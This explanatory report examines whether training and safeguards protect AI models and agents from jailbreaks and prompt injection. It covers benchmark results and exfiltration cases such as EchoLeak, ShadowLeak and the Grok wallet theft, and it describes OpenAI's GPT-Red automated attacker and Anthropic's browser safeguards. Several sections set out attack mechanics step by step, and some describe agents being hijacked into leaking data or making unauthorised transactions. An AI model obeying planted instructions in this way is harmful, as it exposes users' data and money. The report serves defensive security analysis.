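Fable 5's advantage under search mostly disappears when blank replies are excluded. It replied to only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Some of the blanks may come from Fable 5's classifiers rather than its training, and outsiders can't easily check this. The newest model did worst overall, but Franco attacked it with a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the difference. He considers the direction of the result more reliable than its size.

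The rate of harmful answers varied widely by topic. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers in 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation, but in only 1.17% of those about cybersecurity, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. For a company choosing a model for a coding product, the cybersecurity figures matter much more than the overall ranking.

These results support the claim that training alone is not enough. A cheap automated attacker got past the models' refusals thousands of times in total, and any classifiers that were running would have made the models look safer than their training alone made them. The study is weaker evidence about complete products, because Franco didn't model the filters and monitoring that companies add. It also doesn't cover hijacked agents, which need separate tests.

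### How good are the measurements?

Schwinn and colleagues argue that the field measures robustness badly. Researchers disagree about what counts as harmful, and some benchmarks mix dangerous instructions with copyright violations, which some developers never trained their models to avoid. Many studies use a language model as the judge, and a different judge can change the result. Companies also change their models without notice, so others can't repeat the experiments. Automatic attacks were still less effective than skilled human attackers in early 2025, so Schwinn and colleagues thought published tests overstated models' robustness.

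Franco's study is more careful than most, but it shows that the complaint about judges is serious. The strictest of his five judges confirmed 20% of the flagged answers and the most lenient 66.5%. The success rate for Opus 4.8 is 10.39% if one judge's vote is enough and 1.37% if all five must agree. Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 under the most lenient rules and better under the stricter ones. Fable 5 does best under every rule, so that part of the ranking is more reliable.

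Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler tests with clear answers. For example, a developer could train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a hidden trigger, and researchers could try to extract the key, so nobody would need to judge whether an attack had worked. They concede that such tests may miss real attacks. People discovered that rephrasing a request in the past tense got past many models' refusals, which automated attacks hadn't revealed. For a security-sensitive product, it probably makes sense to use the simple tests to compare defences and messier ones to look for unexpected attacks.

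### Does a rising cost refute the claim?

Another measure of robustness is how long experts need to break a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

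Xander Davies gives the times behind this figure in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute. The team took about 10 minutes to break the first model and over seven hours to break the second. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. The improvement is also narrow. On one model, jailbreaks for biological misuse took around five hours, while those for other harmful requests took around 10 minutes.

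Davies attributes the gains to companies deliberately investing in separate classifiers as well as extra training. More capable models were only slightly more robust in a competition his team helped run. Some of the 40-fold rise, perhaps most, comes from the classifiers, so it doesn't show that training alone is enough.

This result is better evidence against the claim that training plus safeguards is not enough, but whether it refutes that claim depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Seven hours of expert work is a lot of effort to get a rude poem but very little to get help with a weapon. A universal jailbreak can also be reused, so if it yields a thousand harmful answers before the company notices and fixes it, seven hours comes to about 25 seconds per answer. Detecting and fixing a jailbreak quickly can therefore matter as much as making it hard to find.

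If the time needed for an attack rose another 40-fold, an expert would need about 280 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. That would put off many criminals, though probably not a government. Davies expects attackers to improve too, and thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated ones. The increase so far may already be enough for products where an attacker could gain only a few hundred pounds, but where a single successful attack would be a disaster, it helps without yet making the product safe.

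All these costs apply only when the attacker has to use the developer's own service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and further training can strip out its refusals. Davies reports much less progress in protecting open-weight models, and Franco's attacking models were uncensored versions of them. A firm that customises a model with its own data may also weaken the refusals by accident, because the training changes the same weights and the data may contain no examples of refusing. The firm should repeat the safety tests on its own version, since the developer's system card describes a different model. It can still add classifiers and permissions if it runs the model on its own servers, but if it gives customers the weights, it has to assume that some of them will remove the refusals.

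## Data leaks through Microsoft 365 Copilot and other shipped assistants

Most experiments on refusals tested models without the filters and permissions that companies add to their products. Microsoft 365 Copilot had several of these safeguards, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could get confidential data out of it by sending one email. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, which the researchers named EchoLeak, and knows of no criminal who used it.

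### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, and it can read the emails and files that its user can open. When the user asks a question, Copilot searches these for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the same prompt as internal documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the company and can't query Copilot, but can only email an employee and wait until the employee asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email.

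Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but it could leak data through an image in its answer. The attacker's text got the model to pick sensitive details out of its context and write them into the image's web address. Displaying the image meant requesting it from the server at that address, and the request carried the details to the attacker. The employee saw an answer with what looked like a broken image. The email also contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention it, so nothing in the answer pointed to the sender.

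The attack got past four protections:

- Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email, which read like an ordinary business request.
- The model's training didn't stop it from following the instructions.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but failed to recognise one way of writing them.
- A browser rule blocked images from unapproved servers, but an approved Microsoft service would fetch outside content on request, and so passed the data on.

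The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). These scores measure how serious a flaw is, not how often it is exploited. Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. However, the repair took about four months, and a victim would have had little reason to report a broken image.

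*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a predecessor of EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw from February 2024. A phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, and the data leaked if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Six months later, Aim Security had EchoLeak, which needed no click.

Other companies' products leaked in similar ways. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He blames the "lethal trifecta", his term for a system that has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent had all three when users connected it to Gmail. In an attack called ShadowLeak, which researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, hidden text in an email made the agent look for sensitive data and send it to the attacker's website. OpenAI fixed the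 flaw in early August.

These repeated leaks support the middle reading of the claim, that training plus safeguards is not enough. They give less support to the strongest reading, that no design is safe enough, because some had a simple remedy. After researchers found that Amazon Q for Business could leak data through links, Amazon stopped it from displaying links. An attacker can't get around that by rewording an email, though data may still leak in other ways.

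Reddy and Gujral recommend a hard separation between outside text and trusted content. They suggest, among other things, putting tags around outside text and instructing the model not to obey anything inside them. Tags don't create a hard separation, because they have the same weakness as ChatML's role markers. Excluding outside emails from the prompt would be much more reliable. Microsoft has reportedly added options to do this in some contexts, but Copilot is less useful if it can't read customers' emails.

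### The flaws published in July 2026

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. The agents had access to valuable accounts and tools, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, sees the same pattern in all of the attacks. However, the attacks had different causes, and better training could have fixed only some of them.

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on websites where the user is logged in. It has nine built-in tasks, including one that reads Gmail, and a click on Anthropic's website can start them. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a program. The firm Manifold Security found that the extension never checked this record, so another extension could forge a click and start a task (The Hacker News, 2026).

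By default, Claude then asks the user for approval before reading anything. Manifold rated the flaw high severity in this mode, and critical if the user had switched on a mode in which Claude acts without asking. OffSeq notes that the victim must first install a malicious extension, and that the attacker can start the nine tasks but can't write new instructions for Claude.

Manifold reported the flaw in Claude for Chrome on 21 May 2026 and found it still present in the 7 July version, according to TechRadar. Anthropic had closed the reports as resolved. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* reports that, in Manifold's view, a patch had changed what other programs could request but not which programs could make requests.

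In this attack, Claude carries out a task that Anthropic wrote and that appears to come from the user, without anyone having to mislead the model. Safety training would not help, and the attack success rates that Anthropic publishes for Claude in the browser would be the same with or without the flaw. Programmers can fix the flaw completely by checking who clicked, because it is an ordinary confused deputy problem.

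In the same month, the security firm LayerX published BioShocking, an attack in which a web page misled the models in six AI browsers and extensions into acting as if they were inside a game. The models then copied the user's login details and sent them to the attacker. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* points out that the attack required no conventional software bug. OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, and Perplexity declined to act.

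An attack on Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, combined both kinds of failure. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes how hidden text on a web page made Kiro change its own settings and connect to a server that the attacker controlled. The model shouldn't have followed the text, and the tool shouldn't have let the model change those settings unsupervised. The forged click depends on the attacker's code running in the victim's browser, which contradicts Adversa AI's claim that July's attacks all came in through content the agent read rather than code the attacker ran.

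| Attack | Would a model that ignored hostile text have stopped it? | Would a change in ordinary software have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes, by blocking the image request |
| ShadowLeak | Yes | Yes, by limiting which sites the agent could visit while it had access to email |
| BioShocking | Yes | Partly, by keeping login details out of the agent's reach |
| Kiro | Yes | Yes, by locking the settings |
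| Claude for Chrome | No | Yes, by checking who clicked |

The middle column describes a model that nobody has built. Real training would only have made the first four attacks less likely to work. A software change that closes one route stops every attack through it, however the attack is worded, but the attacker can look for another route, as happened with Copilot after July 2024.

Asking the user for approval also doesn't always prevent leaks. In August 2026, the firm Zenity demonstrated an attack in which a malicious email made Claude in Chrome extract Gmail data and share the user's Google Drive with the attacker, according to CTech. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity defeated the mode in which Claude asks before acting. Zenity advises assuming that someone will hijack the agent and removing any access it doesn't need.

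### Injections on the web and in live traffic

All of these attacks were researchers' demonstrations, so they reveal little about how often criminals do the same. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion public web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude pages such as tutorials. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Results from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

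| Apparent purpose (an injection can have several) | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

About 78% of the injections were in the website's own content rather than in material from users or from people advertising jobs and goods. Many look like attempts to stop AI companies from copying the site. Even the 13 attempts at data theft were mostly crude, and nine of them were only requests for the system's own instructions.

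Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections. The commercial closed models followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials (0.6%), and small open models did so in 4.2%. In six trials, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. These rates are reassuring about the injections now on the web, but most of those are not serious attacks, and the tested models had no tools to misuse. Gray Swan's trained attacker did much better against Fable 5.1.

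The search probably missed the most dangerous injections. It looked for known English phrases, whereas the EchoLeak email was worded to avoid sounding like an injection. The search also didn't cover private mailboxes, and it could miss injections that websites show only to AI agents. The count is therefore a lower bound, and it mostly covers injections that people made little effort to hide.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a similar search of the web. The injections it found were mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and messages meant to keep AI systems away. A few were attempts to steal data, but Google found no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Injections that Google classified as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year, though from what seems to be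 a low base.

Security companies see more criminal intent in the traffic they monitor. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, reported that 14.2% of the injections the group had detected were meant to destroy data and 9.5% were meant to get past AI content moderation. In one case, a scam page selling "military glasses" contained hidden text telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an ad reviewer in use.

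Criminals have also started selling tools for this. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, at prices from about $150 a month. One calendar invitation contained an instruction for the agent to upload data and then delete the instruction. Advertisements on criminal forums are evidence that sellers expect buyers, but they don't show that the tools work. Tarre (2026) notes in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that it is uncertain how reliably agents would obey the hidden instructions.

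### Confirmed losses

In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. The clearest loss happened that same month. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that an attacker tricked Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, a bot that moves cryptocurrency on command, into transferring tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000.

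The tokens were in a wallet that Bankr, the company behind the bot, had created for Grok's account on X. The attacker sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer functions, then posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded the message, and Bankrbot treated the decoded text as an order from the wallet's owner. Bankr says it has recovered about 80% of the money and that the rest is in dispute, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

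Better training might have made Grok suspicious, but decoding Morse code is a normal thing for a chatbot to do. The more serious mistake was letting anything Grok posted move money. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* names spending limits, a list of approved recipients and human confirmation as relevant controls. According to the security firm Zealynx, Bankr's founder confirmed that an earlier version of the bot had refused transfers triggered by Grok's replies, and that Bankr had removed this protection before launch. A fairly simple safeguard would probably have prevented this, so the theft is good evidence against relying on the model's behaviour alone.

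### Is the risk tolerable?

A company choosing an assistant could reasonably point out that these losses are tiny. Microsoft and OpenAI fixed EchoLeak and ShadowLeak without any sign of a victim, and most prompt injections now on the web are harmless. Ordinary phishing, which tricks people rather than models, is still highly effective, and companies accept that risk because email is so useful. On this view, a buyer should give more weight to actual losses than to attacks that researchers have shown are possible.

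The number of targets is growing. By mid-2024 more than 10,000 businesses had integrated Copilot. Claude's Chrome extension had over 3 million users when researchers disclosed an earlier flaw that let a website inject prompts, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have held back from attacking AI systems because tricking people works so well, and expects more attacks as the number of worthwhile targets grows. If Proofpoint is right, losses are low more because of criminals' habits than because the defences are good, and they could rise quickly even if the products get no worse.

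Hijacks are also hard to detect. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the monitoring software on a company's computers might have recorded nothing. If companies noticed one in 50 such thefts (an invented figure), five known victims would imply about 250 in total.

This second point applies much more to data than to money. Owners usually notice when money disappears, and the Grok theft became public quickly. If criminals were regularly emptying accounts through AI agents, there would probably be many more confirmed cases by now, so the low count is decent evidence that such theft was still rare in mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence that data theft was rare, because copied emails and files stay where they were and their owners may not notice. The lack of reported victims is therefore little reassurance for a company whose assistant reads both outside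 mail and confidential documents, particularly if the company has no record of what the assistant sent out.

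## OpenAI's Atlas browser and training against an automated attacker

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". At the time it was selling ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser whose agent mode lets the model read pages, click and type much as the user would. The agent can act in any account the user is logged in to, so an attacker who hijacks it could forward private email or send money.

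OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update to the browser. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and says the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. The browser's agent can encounter hostile text almost anywhere, including in emails, shared documents, calendar invitations and forum posts. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

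OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate either. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), published a month earlier, likewise compares it to phishing and states that the company wants an agent to be as reliable as a trustworthy colleague who knows about security. On this view, Atlas can be safe enough to use even if some attacks will always get through, just as email is. This is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how often attacks succeed and how much harm each one does.

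The comparison is also imperfect because every Atlas user relies on much the same model, so one trick can work on many of them. But the shared model also lets OpenAI improve every user's defenses at once, which nobody can do for the victims of a phishing campaign. When OpenAI found a new class of attacks in late 2025, it trained a new version of the agent to resist them and sent it to every Atlas user.

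### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's training against prompt injections starts from a ranking of the sources that give a model instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, proposed teaching models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The current ranking, from highest to lowest, is OpenAI's own system instructions, the developer, the user, and text from tools, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI trains the model on conversations with conflicting instructions and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one.

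The ranking also covers conflicts between developers and users. If a developer tells the model to keep a PIN secret and the user tries to talk it into revealing the PIN, the model should follow the developer's instruction. OpenAI calls this a direct prompt injection, although it is closer to a jailbreak as defined earlier, since the attacker is the user. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) also treats ordinary jailbreaks as failures of the hierarchy when they make a model act against higher-ranked instructions. The main threat to Atlas, however, is indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues demonstrated on Bing Chat.

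In 2024 the researchers trained their models never to follow instructions found while browsing or using tools. The rule is clear but too strict for an assistant whose user says "do what Anna asks", and they planned to refine it. They also wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and left open whether models could become robust enough for high-stakes agents.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains why the ranking of instructions is hard to teach. A model may break a developer's rule because it is generally bad at following instructions, so the failure reveals little about how it ranks them. The model can also learn to refuse whenever anything looks odd, which scores well but makes it useless. Training on the paper's dataset raised the average score of a small model, GPT-5-Mini, on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. But the hierarchy,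 like the role markers in ChatML, is a learned convention, and no mechanism forces the model to follow it.

### How the attacker and the defender train

A developer needs examples of attacks to teach a model the hierarchy. People can write only a limited number. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model soon learns the patterns in a small collection but remains vulnerable to an adaptive attacker. OpenAI therefore trains a second language model to produce the attacks.

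The automated attacker that OpenAI used for Atlas in 2025 drafted a prompt injection and sent it to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revised its text and tried again several times before submitting a final attack. Reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat whatever had succeeded. According to OpenAI, it could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

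GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of the same idea. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and spent about as much computation as it uses for the same stage of training on its main products. The attacker and a group of defending models train together, in rounds that go roughly like this:

1. The training software picks a task, such as answering a question from someone's email, and one of the defenders.
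2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of one email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something an outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns nothing for these.
5. The defender works on the task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
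6. The software adjusts both models according to their rewards.

The defender has to finish its task because a model that ignored all email would be safe but useless. The variety of defenders also matters because, when the researchers used only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. A defender trained on those would have learned little about the rest. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already trained several earlier models against GPT-Red's predecessors.

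OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 competition, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Some of this advantage comes from being able to test attacks on the target first. GPT-5.5, with no special training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

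GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI does not give the public access to GPT-Red.

### Attack success rates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

On 3 August 2026, OpenAI added results against GPT-Red to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates for the model's three versions, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives the results for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Sol in October.

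| Share of GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |

These rates count every attempt, including the drafts GPT-Red tries before it finds one that works, so the share of scenarios it breaks is higher.

The improvement is large. GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of the attacks in an older OpenAI test, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0%. The test used a fixed set of attacks on models that search the web or call other software, and OpenAI has since dropped it because recent models do too well on it. OpenAI also reports that the training didn't affect the model's normal abilities, so the improvement didn't come from making the model refuse more.

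Astra's 0.21% attack success rate is the strongest evidence in these figures that training alone might be enough. That rate would be excellent for a chatbot. For the email assistant, it means that a stranger who sent one attack to each of a thousand companies could expect about two to succeed, if the attacks were as good as GPT-Red's average attempt. This estimate assumes that the rate in OpenAI's scenarios carries over to real mailboxes, where it could be higher or lower. GPT-Red could watch the target's reasoning, which a real attacker usually can't do, but it could only change one tool response or a few files, while a real attacker might plant text in many places.

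### Why indirect attacks succeed more often

GPT-Red's indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 75 times as often as its direct ones. One likely reason is that the direct tests involve simple rules. For instance, a developer tells the model never to reveal a PIN, and a short program checks whether the model revealed it. The rule is stated in the conversation, and the model only has to keep following it when the user argues.

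In an indirect attack, there is often no rule against the specific harm. A coding agent told to get a project running has to read the project's files, which normally contain instructions, such as installation steps. An attacker can add one that looks just like the others. The agent can't ignore them all, so it has to work out which ones the user would want it to follow, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

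Some of the gap may come from the tests rather than the models, since nobody has matched the two sets of scenarios for difficulty. The gap has also shrunk a lot in absolute terms. But GPT-6 Sol, the everyday model, still does much worse than Astra on indirect attacks, though it matches Astra on direct ones. A company building on a cheaper model shouldn't assume it gets the flagship's protection.

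### Attacks the attacker didn't find

Training against GPT-Red is a big improvement on training with a fixed collection of prompts, because GPT-Red keeps adapting its attacks to whatever still works. But the rate OpenAI reports is an average over GPT-Red's attacks, so it doesn't show how well the best possible attack would do. A model trained this way can be well protected against attacks that resemble GPT-Red's and still be vulnerable to a kind that GPT-Red never produced.

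OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 hierarchy training but hadn't trained it through self-play. An early version of GPT-Red then discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which planted text passes for the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of them, while GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. So training on the attacker's attacks repairs a weakness well once the attacker has found it, but OpenAI's earlier training had done little to protect against this one.

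Wallace and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.6 handles attacks it hasn't trained on. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole groups of tasks, including all agentic coding tasks. Across these held-out tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so ordinary attacks would succeed less often, and errors in some scenarios make a perfect score impossible. Even so, these results are well below the 96% that the system card implies. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, but those attacks were old by then and couldn't adapt to it.

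The best check is an attacker from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan, the security firm whose attacker also tested Fable 5.1, ran 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions against both generations of OpenAI's models. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviours tested.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
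| GPT-Red, indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

Astra improved six times as much against OpenAI's own attacker as against the outside attacks. If Gray Swan's attacks had done no better than GPT-Red's 0.21% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would have succeeded in at most about 3% of cases, but the actual rate was 8.5%. One would expect a gap like this if some of the training's benefit applies only to GPT-Red's style of attack. However, the scenarios also differ and Gray Swan had selected its attacks, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the training.

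It probably flatters Astra in other ways. The attacks date from the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so the people who wrote them had probably never tried them on it. OpenAI describes the version that Gray Swan tested as having safeguards enabled, and the training alone might have done worse. (Comparing these rates with other companies' needs a shared benchmark.)

Robustness to injections also doesn't guarantee robustness to jailbreaks. GPT-Red had spent less of its training on jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them about as well as its predecessor did. GPT-6 Astra did better, even against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training, which is some evidence that robustness can generalise. But later models don't automatically keep these gains. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance in these two models,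 released in November 2026, and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz adds that this only partly made up for the problem. An operator should therefore test each new model before upgrading, rather than rely on the old model's results.

OpenAI replies that it only has to stay ahead of attackers. It should find most attacks before criminals do, because it can read its models' private reasoning, knows its own defences and has more computing power than almost any attacker. This argument is plausible for criminals who write injections by hand, and in November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique widely. It is less convincing for well-funded attackers, who can train their own attacking models, as Gray Swan has done. OpenAI also has to find nearly every serious weakness, because a single one it misses may be enough for an attacker.

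### What Atlas adds outside the model

OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone. Separate AI monitors look for injections and block them, and OpenAI can update these faster than it can retrain the model. Like other filters, they can miss a reworded attack. Other protections in Atlas are more like ordinary software:

- In logged-out mode, the agent starts without access to the user's accounts. A hijacked agent can't read a mailbox it isn't logged in to.
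- In Watch Mode, the agent works on a sensitive site only while the user keeps that tab open, and pauses if they switch away.

The agent also asks for confirmation before certain steps, such as buying something or sending an email. Whether this is a hard barrier depends on how OpenAI builds it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI puts the confirmation policy in the system message and trains the model to follow it as part of the instruction hierarchy. This lets OpenAI change the policy quickly and lets developers adapt it to their products. But the model decides when to ask, so an attacker who has got it to disobey the user might also get it to skip the confirmation. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes made unauthorised transactions with the policy in place, even when nobody was attacking it.

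If Atlas's confirmations work this way, they depend partly on safety training and may fail when it does. A program that held every outgoing email until the user clicked a button would not have this problem. TechRepublic similarly recommends having application code check each of the agent's actions against what the user has authorised, and requiring human approval for payments, data exports and the use of login details.

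OpenAI also advises users to stay logged out where possible, to read confirmation requests carefully and to give the agent specific tasks rather than broad discretion over their email. In the resignation demonstration, the user had given the agent a specific task that required access to the mailbox. Of these precautions, only the confirmation request could have stopped the resignation, provided the hijacked agent made one and the user read it.

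## Attack rates for Claude in the browser from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic sells products much like Atlas. Claude can act in a user's browser through the Claude for Chrome extension or through Claude Cowork, which can also work with files on the user's computer. Anthropic tests these products with their safeguards on and off and publishes the attack success rate for each, so readers can estimate how much of the protection comes from training. In July 2026 it reported that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios with the safeguards on. This is the best evidence so far that training plus safeguards is enough.

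### The scan and the action check

Anthropic trains Claude to resist prompt injection in roughly the way OpenAI trains its models. When it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic said it planted injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. It also adds two safeguards around the model.

One is a scan of incoming content by the injection probes from the coding tests on Fable 5.1. The scan flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. In February 2026 Anthropic explained that a flag mainly alerts the model, which can then take the warning into account. If the scan still works this way, its effect depends partly on training, because the warning helps only if the model responds to it.

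The other safeguard is a classifier that checks the model's actions, such as submitting a form or sending an email, before they run and can block those it classifies as dangerous. This can work even if the model has been completely fooled. However, the classifier is itself a trained model, not a fixed rule in ordinary code.

Anthropic offers the scan and the action check together as "auto mode", which is now the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, and optional in its browser products. Cowork runs the scan even when auto mode is off. An automatic check also relies less on the user's vigilance. Anthropic had advised Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions, and VentureBeat quotes Willison's objection that this wasn't fair to people who don't program.

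Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the scan and the action check independently. Suppose each misses one attack in ten (an invented figure). If their mistakes are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if the same attacks tend to fool both, as many as one in ten could get through. Some independence is plausible, since one classifier checks what the model reads and the other checks what it does. But Anthropic's recent browser results give only the combined effect, so outsiders can't tell how independent the two are.

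### The browser results

The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded. Claude could reason at length before acting ("extended thinking") in the tests from July and September 2026, but not in the February test.

| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | November 2025, with the safeguards from the August 2025 preview | 100 | 13.8% | 10.7% |
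| Opus 4.5 | November 2025, with improved safeguards | 100 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026, 389 scenarios | 10 | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026, 129 scenarios, auto mode | 10 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026, 129 scenarios, auto mode | 10 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026, 110 scenarios, auto mode | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |

The tests changed between February and July 2026, so these rows don't show a trend in Claude's robustness. Without safeguards, the attack success rate had fallen to a very low level by February and was about 60 times higher in July. In the earlier tests, an automated attacker tried and combined techniques that were already known to work. For the July test, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers (people it pays to attack its products) and chose scenarios in which the model was certain to see the attacks. It didn't publish a result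 for Opus 4.6 on that test, so Opus 4.8 may have been less robust than Opus 4.6 or may just have faced better attacks.

The same model can score differently in different tests. For instance, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts in the July test and 2.09% in the September test, so comparisons between models are only meaningful within one test.

Even within one test, newer and more capable models aren't always safer. In July, without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts on Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5, one of its most capable. Extended thinking didn't reliably help either, and raised the rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%. Because models differ this much, a buyer can't assume that Fable 5.1's results apply to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026.

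### How much comes from training

Each test included an older model and a newer one. Comparing them with safeguards off gives a rough idea of what the newer model's training achieved, and turning the safeguards on gives an idea of what they add.

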